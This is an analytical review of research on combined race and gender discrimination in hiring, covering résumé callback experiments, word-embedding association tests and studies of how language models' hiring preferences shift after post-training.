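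For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They sent each vacancy up to eight applications, in pairs, one with a White name and one with a Black name. The companies contacted 25.1% of the White applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants within 30 days.

The table gives the rates by cell in percent and the interaction in percentage points. The cell rates for Kline and colleagues are estimates calculated from the overall rates and the gender gap within each race.

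| Experiment | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, all jobs | 8.9 | 9.9 | 5.8 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, women in sales jobs only | 8.9 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 6.8 | +1.5 |
| Kline and colleagues | 24.7 | 25.4 | 23.4 | 22.7 | −1.4 |

The first row compares men and women applying for different jobs, so it is weak evidence that race and gender effects add up, even though the numbers fit that pattern. Bertrand and Mullainathan used male names almost only for sales jobs and most of the female names for administrative and clerical jobs. With the women restricted to sales jobs, the racial gap is about 3.0 points for men and 1.5 for women, which would fit the theory that minority men are the main targets. But the difference between these gaps has a standard error of roughly 2.3 points, so the data are compatible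 with a larger racial gap for either gender.

Kline and colleagues had a sample large enough to look for an interaction between race and gender, and found one in the opposite direction. A female name raised the contact rate by 0.7 percentage points for White applicants and lowered it by 0.7 points for Black applicants. Black women therefore had the lowest rate, and the racial gap was about twice as large among women as among men. Overall, men and women had almost exactly the same contact rate.

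This is the best American evidence of a distinct penalty for Black women, but it is not overwhelming. The interaction is 2.4 times its standard error, which would be convincing if it were the only one tested, but it was one of eight interactions between race and other resume details. A joint test of all eight gave a p-value of 0.065.

Employers also differed widely around this average. The standard deviation of the gender gap across companies was 2.7 points, with some companies favoring men and others women. Clothing stores tended to prefer women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to prefer men. People may not have made all these decisions, since the applications went through the companies' online hiring systems. But the gaps varied little between the outside vendors that run those systems, and Kline and colleagues took this to suggest that screening software does not explain the differences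 between companies.

Comparisons of models with employers usually leave out the combinations of race and gender. Wang and colleagues use human benchmarks of 32% fewer positive responses for Black candidates and 4% more for women. Gao and colleagues take their racial benchmark from the two American experiments. Such figures can show whether a model's racial gap has the same direction as that of employers, but not whether the model treats Black women as employers do.

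### Callbacks in Europe

Di Stasio and Larsen analyzed an experiment that sent over 19,000 applications to employers in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Each vacancy received one application, with gender and ethnic background assigned at random. Names, cover letters and language skills signaled ethnic background, as did photographs in the three countries where applicants normally include them.

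The callback rates below are in percent. "Majority" means White applicants with no migration background. "Minority" combines all other backgrounds, including White Europeans from abroad. The interaction is the minority gender gap minus the majority one.

| Occupation (share of women) | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk (75%) | 16 | 28 | 13 | 17 | −8 |
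| Receptionist (73%) | 26 | 41 | 23 | 27 | −11 |
| Store assistant (66%) | 15 | 29 | 14 | 18 | −10 |
| Cook (45%) | 45 | 43 | 31 | 32 | +3 |
| Software developer (15%) | 56 | 61 | 51 | 52 | −4 |
| Skilled trades (3%) | 60 | 49 | 44 | 35 | +2 |
| All occupations tested | 34 | 39 | 26 | 28 | −3 |

Payroll clerk is the occupation closest to the staff accountant in the earlier example. Employers strongly preferred majority women for this job, but minority women received little of that advantage. Their ethnic penalty was 11 points, compared with 3 for minority men. Minority men still had the lowest callback rate, because employers preferred women in both groups.

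Whether Black men or Black women face the larger ethnic penalty depends on the occupation. In the regression that lets the penalties vary with the share of women in a job, Black women lose about 11 points relative to majority women whether the share is 15% or 75%. Black men lose about 21 points relative to majority men at a share of 15%, but only 7 at 75%. Because the gap between men and women reverses, an average over all occupations mostly cancels it out. When Di Stasio and Larsen ignored occupation, they found no statistically significant difference between the ethnic penalties of men and women for any minority group.

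The estimate for male-dominated jobs is less reliable because it comes from a straight line fitted to few such occupations, and the line fits some of them poorly. Among software developers, for example, the penalty for minority men of all backgrounds was only 5 points. In female-dominated jobs, employers called back so few men of any background that the rate for minority men could not be much lower than the rate for other men.

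The results fit none of the theories well. Minority men were not the main targets of discrimination in every job, although social dominance theory predicts that they would be. Asian men had no special difficulty in masculine jobs, where they did better than Black and Middle Eastern men. Black women fared worse than White and Asian women whatever the share of women in the occupation. Their gap with White women narrowed in jobs with more men, which fits the idea that employers see Black women as less feminine. The clearest result is that only White women benefited from applying for jobs that employers associate with women. That matches the finding that people's stereotype of women is largely a stereotype of White women, but the experiment did not measure what these employers believed.

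Other European experiments also conflict. Di Stasio and Larsen cite studies, including one in Sweden and one in the Netherlands, in which minority men faced a larger ethnic penalty than minority women. They also cite a 2016 meta-analysis that found no systematic difference in this penalty between men and women. Occupation could explain some of the disagreement, since experiments with mainly warehouse jobs and those with mainly office jobs may find opposite interactions between gender and ethnicity.

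### Names and social class

Employers might also be reacting to the social class that a name suggests. About 92% of babies given the White names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's study had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 67% for the Black male names and 61% for the Black female names.

They checked whether names with better-educated mothers received more callbacks within each combination of race and gender. The correlation was negative in all four. For example, 77% of mothers of people named Aisha were educated to that level, and Aisha's resumes received callbacks 2.2% of the time, compared with 31% and 9.1% for Latonya. But each combination had only nine names, and some names had only about 70 resumes. Kline and colleagues sent far more applications and found no detectable differences between first names of the same race and gender.

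These checks make it unlikely that employers were responding to small class differences among Black names. They cannot rule out that employers associate all distinctively Black names with poverty, because every name in the group would then carry the same penalty. The class signal also differs slightly by gender. If employers respond to it, the Black female names could produce a larger racial gap among women even if employers treated Black women and Black men of the same class alike. Gao and colleagues used the same name lists to test language models, so their experiment has the same possible confound.

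## What analyses of web text show about combined stereotypes

The students Ghavami and Peplau surveyed described Black women as loud and confident. Researchers have looked for similar associations between groups and traits in large bodies of text, and most of their work on combined groups dates from 2019 to 2024. The language models they examined are very small by current standards and unlikely to be used to screen resumes today, so the results are mainly useful as evidence about the text.

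### Counting words

The simplest method is to count how often words appear together. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, counted sentences that contain a pronoun and an occupation held mostly by men or mostly by women. One of their four corpora was a released sample of WebText, the web pages on which OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2. In that sample, 2.35% of the uses of "he" appeared with a mostly male occupation and 1.13% with a mostly female one. For "she", the figures were 1.55% and 1.74%. In a corpus of books, however, mostly male occupations were more common with both pronouns, and in Wikipedia, mostly female occupations were more common with both.

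Researchers can make the same counts in newer open corpora such as Dolma, but counting works poorly for combined groups. English has a pronoun for women but none for Black women, and distinctively Black first names are fairly rare. If a name occurs in 500 sentences and 0.5% of them mention an occupation of interest, the result depends on two or three sentences.

### The word embedding association test

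Embeddings make better use of sparse data. GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, gives each word a single vector, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Latisha" can therefore be close to "loud" even if the two words never appear in the same sentence.

The standard way to measure such closeness is the word embedding association test, which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced in 2017. They modeled it on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair concepts. The test takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), for example, uses words for mathematics and for the arts as targets and male and female words as attributes. Each target word *w* gets a score:

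*s*(*w*) = average cosine of *w* with the words in *A* − average cosine of *w* with the words in *B*

The effect size compares the two target sets:

*d* = (average *s* in *X* − average *s* in *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all target words

Here is an invented example with two White men's names and two Black women's names:

| Name | Similarity to "skilled" and "reliable" | Similarity to "unskilled" and "unreliable" | *s* |
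|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Matthew | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Latisha | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Keisha | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

The men's names average 0.06 and the women's −0.02. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.045, so *d* is 0.08/0.045, or about 1.8. By convention, a *d* above 0.8 is large.

Researchers check whether chance could explain the gap by shuffling the names between the two sets and counting how often the shuffled gap is at least as big. Four names can be divided between two sets of two in only six ways. The real split gives the largest gap, but it would come up one time in six by chance, so this very large effect is not statistically significant. Published tests usually have at least eight words in each set.

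The effect size also does not measure how big the gap is. If every score in the table were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.8, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) points out that with a single word on each side, *d* is always 2, its maximum, however small the difference. A system that ranks resumes by similarity responds to how far apart the names are, while *d* measures how cleanly they separate.

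### Black women's names and White men's names

Tan and Celis ran the test on names from each combination of race and gender, with pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. A positive number in the table means the first group's names are closer to the pleasant words. BERT is a 2018 language model from Google, trained on Wikipedia and books.

| Comparison | GloVe | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 1.06 | 0.37 |
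| White men and White women | −0.22 | −0.42 |
| White men and Black women | 0.48 | 1.19 |
| White women and Black women | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Black men and Black women | −0.63 | 0.96 |

They concluded that Black women face more bias than Black people or women in general, based on the statistically significant effects across several models. The BERT column fits that conclusion. In the GloVe column, though, Black men's names are the least pleasant, and Black women's names are closer to White men's than Black men's are. So the BERT results roughly fit the theory of double disadvantage, while the GloVe results roughly fit the theory that minority men are the main targets.

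Results could also reverse within a single model. In GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, the comparison of White men with Black women gave −1.15 when Tan and Celis used the names alone and +1.26 when they put them in short sentences such as "Alice is here".

Pleasantness is also different from employability. Tan and Celis tested words for competence, but only for gender and race separately. In GloVe, men's names were closer to competence than women's (1.62), and White names were closer than Black names (1.49). These two results don't determine how close the names of any one combination of gender and race, such as Black women, are to competence.

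### Traits that belong only to the combined group

In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) looked for traits associated in text with a combined gender and ethnic group but not with the gender or the ethnicity alone. They used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl, with twelve first names to represent each of six groups: Black, White and Mexican American men and women.

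To test whether the word "confident" is associated with Black women, the method first measures whether it is closer to Black women's names than to the names of another group, such as White men, and repeats this for every group. If the score passes a threshold in any comparison, the word counts as associated with Black women. The method then compares Black names with White names, and women's names with men's. If "confident" also passes the threshold in either comparison, it is associated with race or gender in general, and the method removes it. The words that remain are the emergent traits.

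Guo and Caliskan tested the method on 98 words, taking the correct answers from Ghavami and Peplau's survey. Their accuracy figures are less impressive when compared with those of a method that answers "no" to every word, which would be right for every word that does not belong to the group.

| Traits to detect | Share of the 98 words that qualify | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
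| Black women, all | 14.3% | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Mexican American women, all | 13.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| Black women, emergent only | 9.2% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Mexican American women, emergent only | 6.1% | 65.3% | 93.9% |

This comparison is slightly unfair, because always predicting "no" would find no traits, and Guo and Caliskan set their threshold to balance hits against false alarms. But they set it on the same 98 words they used for scoring, which makes the result look better than it should. The experiment is weak evidence that Common Crawl contains emergent stereotypes.

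The trait lists in the paper need similar care because they come from the students' answers, and the embeddings did not produce them unprompted. The lists include "assertive", "confident", "aggressive" and "unintelligent" for Black women; "hardworker", "maids" and "uneducated" for Mexican American women; and "leader", "successful" and "intelligent" for White men. All of these would matter to an employer.

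Models such as BERT and GPT-2 give a word a different vector in each sentence, so a single test is not enough. Guo and Caliskan drew sentences from 2014 Reddit comments, ran the association test on 10,000 random combinations, and averaged the results. They paired the names of Black women and White men with the traits people ascribe to each group. The effect size was 1.24 in ELMo (a 2018 model), 0.77 in BERT, 0.07 in GPT and 0.02 in GPT-2.

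Guo and Caliskan conclude that biases against these combined groups are the strongest in every model, but their results for BERT contradict this. With randomly drawn sentences, the ordinary gender test, which links men with careers and women with family, has an effect size of 0.92, larger than in any of the four tests of combined groups. The comparison with race alone is also uneven, because the tests of combined groups use traits that people chose for exactly those groups, while the race tests use general words for pleasant and unpleasant things. The word lists alone could therefore produce a larger effect.

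An appendix to the paper is more relevant to hiring because it compares every pair of groups using the career and family words. The table shows how much closer men's names are to career words than women's names of the same race are. Guo and Caliskan ran the test once with separate random sentences for each model and once with the same sentences for all models.

| Model | White names, random sentences | Black names, random sentences | White names, same sentences | Black names, same sentences |
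|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1.15 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| BERT | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GPT | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

All sixteen effect sizes are positive, so the link between men and careers holds for both races in all four models. There is no sign of a stable interaction between race and gender, however. In BERT and GPT-2, a different draw of sentences changes which race has the larger gender gap. Subtracting one effect size from another also gives only a rough measure of the interaction, since each has its own standard deviation.

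### Whom "woman" and "Black" stand for

Ghavami and Peplau found that people's stereotypes of women default to White women, and their stereotypes of Black people default to Black men. *Unequal Representations* (Lepori, 2020) looked for the same two defaults in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text.

Lepori drew ten Black women's names, ten White women's names and ten words for women, and calculated how dissimilar each pair was. He compared the result with two idealized patterns. In the first, the words for women cluster with the Black names and apart from the White names. In the second, they cluster with the White names. Over 100 draws, the average correlation was 0.091 with the first pattern and 0.669 with the second. A parallel test used words for Black identity, mostly the names of African countries. These words matched Black men's names (0.298) more closely than Black women's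 (0.174).

BERT associated words for women more strongly with Black men's names than with Black women's names, although the results for White names were as expected. Lepori inferred that BERT encodes Black women's names too poorly for the test to use them, probably in part because they are rare in its training text. He replaced the names with sentences such as "The Black woman is here" and found the same asymmetries as in GloVe, but smaller. The asymmetry for womanhood was 0.050 in BERT and 0.110 in GloVe, and the asymmetry for Blackness was 0.253 in BERT and 0.289 in GloVe.

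None of Lepori's words describe work or ability. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) covered both, with 143 occupations and 100 personality traits. They measured whether each word lies closer to words for men or for women, and whether it lies closer to words for White or for Black people. The two differences in closeness are the word's coordinates on a chart, where each quadrant represents one combined group.

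In GloVe vectors from Common Crawl, 59% of occupations fell in the White male quadrant, 20% in the White female, 12% in the Black male and 9% in the Black female. When Charlesworth and colleagues sorted the same occupations by the gender and race of the people who do them, the shares were 48%, 37%, 10% and 5%. The method put 57% of individual occupations in the correct quadrant, not much better than the 48% from answering "White men" every time. It reached 69% on occupations with a clear gender and racial majority. One of its errors was to place accountants with White men, although women are a small majority of US accountants.

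The results for traits depend heavily on the source of the embeddings. The table gives the percentage of traits in each quadrant.

| Embeddings | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 59 | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46 | 21 | 10 | 23 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40 | 24 | 15 | 21 |
| BERT, range over three methods | 26–35 | 45–61 | 2–9 | 6–19 |

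In every row, most traits lie closer to words for White people, which agrees with Lepori's finding that "woman" is implicitly White. The male default holds for the three older kinds of embedding, but in BERT, White women have the most traits. Word frequency may explain part of the pattern. Words for White people, which here include nationality terms such as "American", are common and may therefore lie closer to everyday adjectives, whatever those adjectives mean.

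Charlesworth and colleagues then rescaled the axes so that the quadrants held more similar numbers of traits, and checked what kinds of traits each contained. In the Common Crawl vectors, the share of traits that signal competence was 56% for White men, 50% for White women, 43% for Black men and 52% for Black women. The share was higher for men than for women among White people, but lower among Black people. Black men had the lowest share overall, which resembles the penalty some hiring experiments report. But each quadrant held about 25 of the 100 traits, so the nine-point gap between Black men and Black women amounts to about two adjectives.

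Social class made a far bigger difference than race. Competent traits made up 78% of the traits in the rich White quadrant and 69% in the rich Black quadrant, compared with 26% in the poor White quadrant and 25% in the poor Black quadrant. If a model associates a first name with poverty, this pattern could lower the candidate's score even if race has no effect.

The chart combines separate measurements of gender and race, so it cannot show a trait that text links to Black women but not to women or Black people in general. Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that this method may not suit theories in which combined identities are more than the sum of their parts.

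### A check with whole sentences

Bao and Gries had twelve BERT-type models fill in the blank in sentences such as "Most ___ men are intelligent", instead of using names or crossed axes. They compared the probabilities of "Asian" and "Black", then did the same with the opposite trait, such as "unintelligent", so that a word's general frequency would largely cancel out. The models' training text included Wikipedia, books, news, Twitter and web pages shared on Reddit.

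Positive numbers mean that the models link the trait more with Asian than with Black people of that gender.

| Trait | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Assertive | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Sociable | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Trustworthy | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Masculine | −0.46 | 0.00 |

The racial difference in stereotypes about capability and assertiveness, the traits that matter most in an accountant, is similar for men and women. Stereotypes about masculinity and trustworthiness differ between Asian and Black men, but not between Asian and Black women. Bao and Gries connect the trust result with an experiment in which scientists were less willing to share data when Chinese men, but not Chinese women, asked for it. The interaction among race, gender and trait is statistically significant but accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance.

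The web text results match much of what people say in surveys, including the stereotype of Asians as intelligent and unassertive. They differ on warmth, since surveys usually find that people see Asians as cold. The analysis had no White comparison group, so it cannot show whether either group is at a disadvantage relative to White candidates.

### Why removing gender and race separately may not be enough

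Developers have tried to remove such associations from embeddings. The classic method takes pairs such as "he" and "she", finds the direction in which they differ, and subtracts each word's component along that direction. Afterward, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". A developer could then repeat the procedure for race.

A little algebra shows what this can miss. Write the average vector for each group's names as a sum of four parts, where *m* is common to all, *g* is the gender part, *r* the race part and *i* the interaction:

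- Black women: *m* + *g* + *r* + *i*
- Black men: *m* − *g* + *r* − *i*
- White women: *m* + *g* − *r* − *i*
- White men: *m* − *g* − *r* + *i*

The average vectors for women and men differ by 2*g*, and those for Black and White names differ by 2*r*. Removing those two directions leaves *m* + *i* for Black women and White men, and *m* − *i* for Black men and White women, unless *i* lies along *g* or *r*. Women and men then have the same average vector, and so do Black and White names. But a trait word that points along *i* is still closer to Black women and White men than to Black men and White women, as in the crossed pattern of scores described earlier.

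Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, tested several ways to reduce bias in word embeddings trained on 56 million sentences from Reddit. Two of them added or averaged the separate gender and race directions and removed the result. Both left the names of combined groups more closely associated with their stereotypes than in the untreated embeddings. Their own method removes the single direction closest to both the gender and race directions. It reduced the combined associations more than the other methods did, including one that used lists of names for each combined group.

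Cheng and colleagues removed gender, race and religion one after another and measured the associations for each category separately. They found that the removals interfered with each other. When they removed religion first, then race, then gender, the racial associations ended up slightly stronger than at the start. They did not measure combined associations after these successive removals, which is the case the algebra above covers.

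Even on a single axis such as gender, subtraction may remove bias only superficially. Tan and Celis describe work by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who found that a word like "receptionist" may lose its link to "she" but stay far from "captain", so it is still recognizably feminine.

### From associations to hiring scores

These measurements depend on researchers' word choices, which have nothing to do with employers. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* shows that changing the attribute words can change the association test's result, and that if the attribute words differ in frequency, the test can report a bias even when the target words have none. Gender tests mostly avoid the frequency problem because "man" and "woman" are about equally common, but first names are less evenly matched. Guo and Caliskan's detection method uses names as the attribute words, so comparing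 common White names with rare Black names could produce spurious traits. The same problem affects resume-ranking experiments.

A result near zero is also hard to interpret. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes that the association test can confirm a stereotype but cannot rule one out. GPT-2's score of 0.02 for Black women and White men may mean that the model lacks the association, or that the test did not detect it with these names and traits.

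The most serious doubt is whether an association affects what a system does. Cheng and colleagues put their treated embeddings into a classifier that flags toxic comments, and measured how much its error rates differed between groups. Their best method for combined associations changed the gender disparity from 1.27 to 1.22 and the racial disparity from 0.64 to 0.66. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had reported in 2021 that bias measured in embeddings does not reliably predict bias in applications. Hiring is a different task from toxicity detection, and a resume contains far more information than a comment. Still, if removing an association barely changes a classifier's errors, finding one in web text is a poor basis for predicting that a hiring model will score Latisha below Daniel.

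## Whether the associations survive training

A web stereotype about Black men can lower the score of Demetrius Williams, the invented accountant, only if the training text contains the association, the base model learns it, post-training leaves it in place, and the hiring prompt activates it. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but mostly for gender alone or race alone.

| Step | How researchers test it | Attributes tested |
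|---|---|---|
| The corpus contains the association | Counting words, measuring embeddings | Gender and race combined, mostly in older corpora |
| The base model learns it | Comparing a corpus with what a model writes; training one design on different corpora | Gender, or identity groups one at a time |
| Post-training keeps or changes it | Comparing base and post-trained versions | Gender and race, with few tests of their interaction |
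| The hiring prompt activates it | Comparing a model's associations with its decisions | Mostly one attribute at a time |

### From web text to a base model

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender stereotypes about jobs from the Dolma corpus to OLMo 7B, a model trained on it. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%.

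The model then wrote about each occupation from neutral, flattering or unflattering prompts such as "On a typical day, the accountant ...". A text counted as male or female only if all its gendered words were of that gender. The base model's texts closely followed the gender split in the corpus but exaggerated it. Women's share differed from an even split by an average of 25 percentage points in Dolma and 35 in the base model's texts.

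Training the same kind of model on different corpora gives stronger evidence that associations come from the text than finding the same associations in one corpus and one model. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained four sizes of BERT on either Common Crawl or Wikipedia. Larger models trained on Common Crawl produced more negative language about groups such as Muslims and gay people, while larger models trained on Wikipedia associated occupations more strongly with one gender. The models had the same design, so the difference came from the text.

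Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models to flag toxic comments. Differences between groups in false alarms generally shrank as the models grew, whichever corpus the models were first trained on. But models of every size kept treating words like "gay" as toxic, which Ali and colleagues attribute to the fine-tuning data. These models are tiny by current standards and the task is unrelated to hiring. Still, a model can learn a stereotype from its corpus without the stereotype having much effect on a later task.

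### What post-training did to OLMo

Thaler and colleagues repeated their writing test on two post-trained versions of OLMo 7B, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one with preference tuning as well. The table shows women's share of the texts minus their share in Dolma, in percentage points.

| Sector | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and finance, including accountants | −6 | +16 | +46 |
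| Computing and mathematics | −6 | +18 | +47 |
| Life and social sciences | −5 | +32 | +52 |
| Construction | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Installation and repair | −14 | −3 | +7 |

The final model wrote about women more often than about men in most sectors. Its average distance from an even split was 25 points, the same as Dolma's, but mostly in the opposite direction. Part of the old pattern remained, because women gained least in the jobs people associate with men.

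None of the training data leans toward women. The fine-tuning examples contain 61% male and 39% female words, and even the accepted answers in the preference data lean male. But preference tuning trains a model to favor accepted answers over rejected ones, and the accepted answers had a smaller gender imbalance (12.8%, compared with 20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference pushed the model toward women. If so, a model can acquire a bias opposite to the one in its training data.

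Some of the change between the base model and the post-trained versions may come from the test format, because the base model continued unfinished sentences while the post-trained versions answered questions. The test measures who appears in a text, which could differ from who gets a job.

### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues compared the hiring decisions of 20 post-trained and 9 base models across 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from government data on the skills, schooling and experience the job requires. Each candidate's resume had eight versions, one for each combination of gender, race (Black or White) and disability. A short block of text stated these attributes, so the models did not have to infer them from a name.

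Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates who differed in qualifications and often in demographics too. Wang and colleagues then estimated how much each difference counted:

log(probability of choosing *i* / probability of choosing *j*) = sum of (weight × difference between *i* and *j*)

A weight of 0.1 raises the odds of selection by about 10%. The table gives the weights in the ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models.

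| Difference between candidates | Base models | Post-trained models | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black instead of White | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| General skills, one standard deviation | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Grades, one standard deviation | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
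| Required technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

Post-training raised the advantage for women by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%. These percentages are large because both advantages were tiny before post-training. Given a man and a woman with equal qualifications, the base models would choose the woman 50.6% of the time, and the post-trained models would do so 53.2% of the time. Still, all 20 post-trained models favored women, and 18 favored Black candidates.

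The female and Black advantages were roughly additive. Across the 20 post-trained models, White women scored 0.13 higher than White men, Black men 0.09 higher and Black women 0.21 higher. The interaction was −0.017, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to +0.01. So if Black women get less than the sum of the two advantages, the shortfall is at most about a third of the gender gap among White candidates. This is good evidence against a large interaction on average across models and occupations, but it doesn't rule out opposite interactions in different jobs, like those Di Stasio and Larsen found among European employers.

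The interaction in the base models was −0.0006, with an interval extending about 0.018 either way. The gender gap in those models is only 0.026, so the experiment could have missed an interaction that is sizable relative to the other effects.

The base models slightly favored Black candidates, and post-training enlarged the preference. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple account in which web stereotypes pass straight into scores. On that account, base models should mark down Black candidates, since they have learned the web's associations and have not yet been trained to be fair. Post-training should then shrink the penalty.

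Results from explicit labels do not fully rule out the simple account. Labels avoid the problems of rare names and social class, but safety training addresses cues such as a line stating that a candidate is Black. A stereotype attached to names like Demetrius might therefore affect a score only when that line is absent.

### Were the base models judging candidates at all?

Defenders of the simple account can also reply that the base models were hardly assessing the candidates. The candidates' characteristics explained almost none of the base models' choices (a pseudo-*R*² of −0.003, compared with 0.289 after post-training).

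Comparing the weights before and after post-training tests this reply. If post-training mainly made the choices less random, it should have multiplied all the weights by a similar factor, and it nearly did. The weights on qualifications grew to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their original size, and those on gender and race to about 5 times. The base estimate for Black candidates is uncertain enough that the true multiple could be as low as 3.5.

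The base models favored women by the equivalent of about 3.3 months of work experience, and the post-trained models by 3.8 months. The preference for Black candidates rose from 2.4 months to 2.9. Measured against grades, both preferences grew by a little over 40%. The reply is therefore largely right about size, since post-training made demographics matter about five times as much to the outcome but only moderately more relative to merit.

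The reply does not explain the direction of the effect. Random answers shrink an effect toward zero without reversing it, so a hidden preference against Black candidates should have appeared as a small penalty. Post-training may also have activated associations that the base models never used, but if so, something else outweighed them, because the post-trained models favored Black candidates.

One result from the base models resembles a web stereotype. They gave women no advantage in the occupations with the fewest women and an advantage of about 0.05 in those with the most. After post-training, these advantages were about 0.11 and 0.15, with no statistically detectable change in the slope. OLMo's texts changed in much the same way. Women gained across occupations, but some of the occupational pattern remained. Wang and colleagues found no clear slope of this kind for race.

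Bone and colleagues provide a second test, in which the base models' choices depended more on qualifications. They compared the base and post-trained versions of ten model families, using names from the experiment by Kline and colleagues and asking each model which of two candidates to call back. How well the candidates matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates for the base models and 16.5% for the post-trained ones. Demographics explained 1.5% and 1.6%, respectively.

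Post-training raised callbacks by about 1.5 percentage points for Black candidates and 1.1 for women. The average shift for Black candidates is close to zero without two model families, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4. The base version of Gemma 3 penalized Black candidates by 7.1 points and that of Granite 4 by 6.5. Post-training reduced Gemma's penalty to 0.2 points and turned Granite's into a 1.0-point advantage. Much of the shift for women came from Nvidia's Nemotron family, where their advantage rose from 3.3 points to 9.8.

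In Gemma and Granite, the base model has a racial penalty that post-training removes, as the simple account predicts. But most leading models share sources of web text, and the models in this experiment generally favored Black candidates. So web text alone can't explain why these two base models differed from the rest.

Bone and colleagues also compared exclusion across the eight combinations of race, gender and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models would call that person back less than half the time. Among the post-trained models, exclusion rates for the eight groups ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Age accounted for most of the spread, with averages of 14.5% for younger candidates and 20.1% for older ones.

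### Looking for the source in post-training

To find the origin of these preferences, Wang and colleagues checked which of Olmo 3's safety examples mention each group, which concern how people see or treat it, and which argue for its equal standing. Disability ranked last on all three measures. Examples arguing for equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the hiring results, in which post-training more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates.

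It fits gender and race less well. Those percentages imply about 10% more examples arguing for racial equality than for gender equality, yet women gained more from post-training than Black candidates did. Olmo 3 is also the only family in the study whose data anyone can inspect, and the other families may differ. Wang and colleagues did not retrain a model without these examples, so the evidence linking the examples to the preferences is only suggestive.

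Wang and colleagues also measured where in the network the preferences appear. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. They started with two candidates labeled as White men without disabilities, changed one label on the first candidate, and recorded how far the numbers moved toward the answer "1", meaning the first candidate. They did this for 1,770 pairs in Olmo 3 32B, before and after post-training.

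Post-training made almost no difference in the early layers. By the final layer, it had shifted the numbers in the candidate's favor by 0.267 for the label "female" and 0.440 for "Black", and slightly against the candidate, by 0.083, for a disability. Because only one label changed at a time, the test included White women and Black men but no Black women, so it cannot show whether the model treats the combination of "Black" and "female" differently from either label alone.

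Unlike human employers, the post-trained models favored Black candidates, by 9% on average. The 32% human penalty mentioned earlier comes from a summary of 169 correspondence studies in several countries. The large US experiment by Kline and colleagues implies a smaller penalty of about 9%. Comparisons with the models are loose because the employers judged applications by name, whereas the models read explicit labels and had to pick one of two candidates.

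### Associations that ordinary tests miss

A model can treat candidates fairly on a direct test and still have learned stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied eight post-trained models from 2023 and 2024. One of them, GPT-4, did well on standard tests. When a question gave too little information to determine, for example, which of two people was lazy, GPT-4 responded 98% of the time that the answer was unknown.

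Bai and colleagues then gave the models lists of words and asked them to write one of two group labels next to each word. They scored the answers with a simple formula:

bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

In one run with school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" next to five arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" next to five sciences and two arts subjects. This gives a bias score of 0.43 (5/7 + 5/7 − 1), where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. In another run, it labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black". Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared. The exceptions were negative associations with Asian and with Hispanic names.

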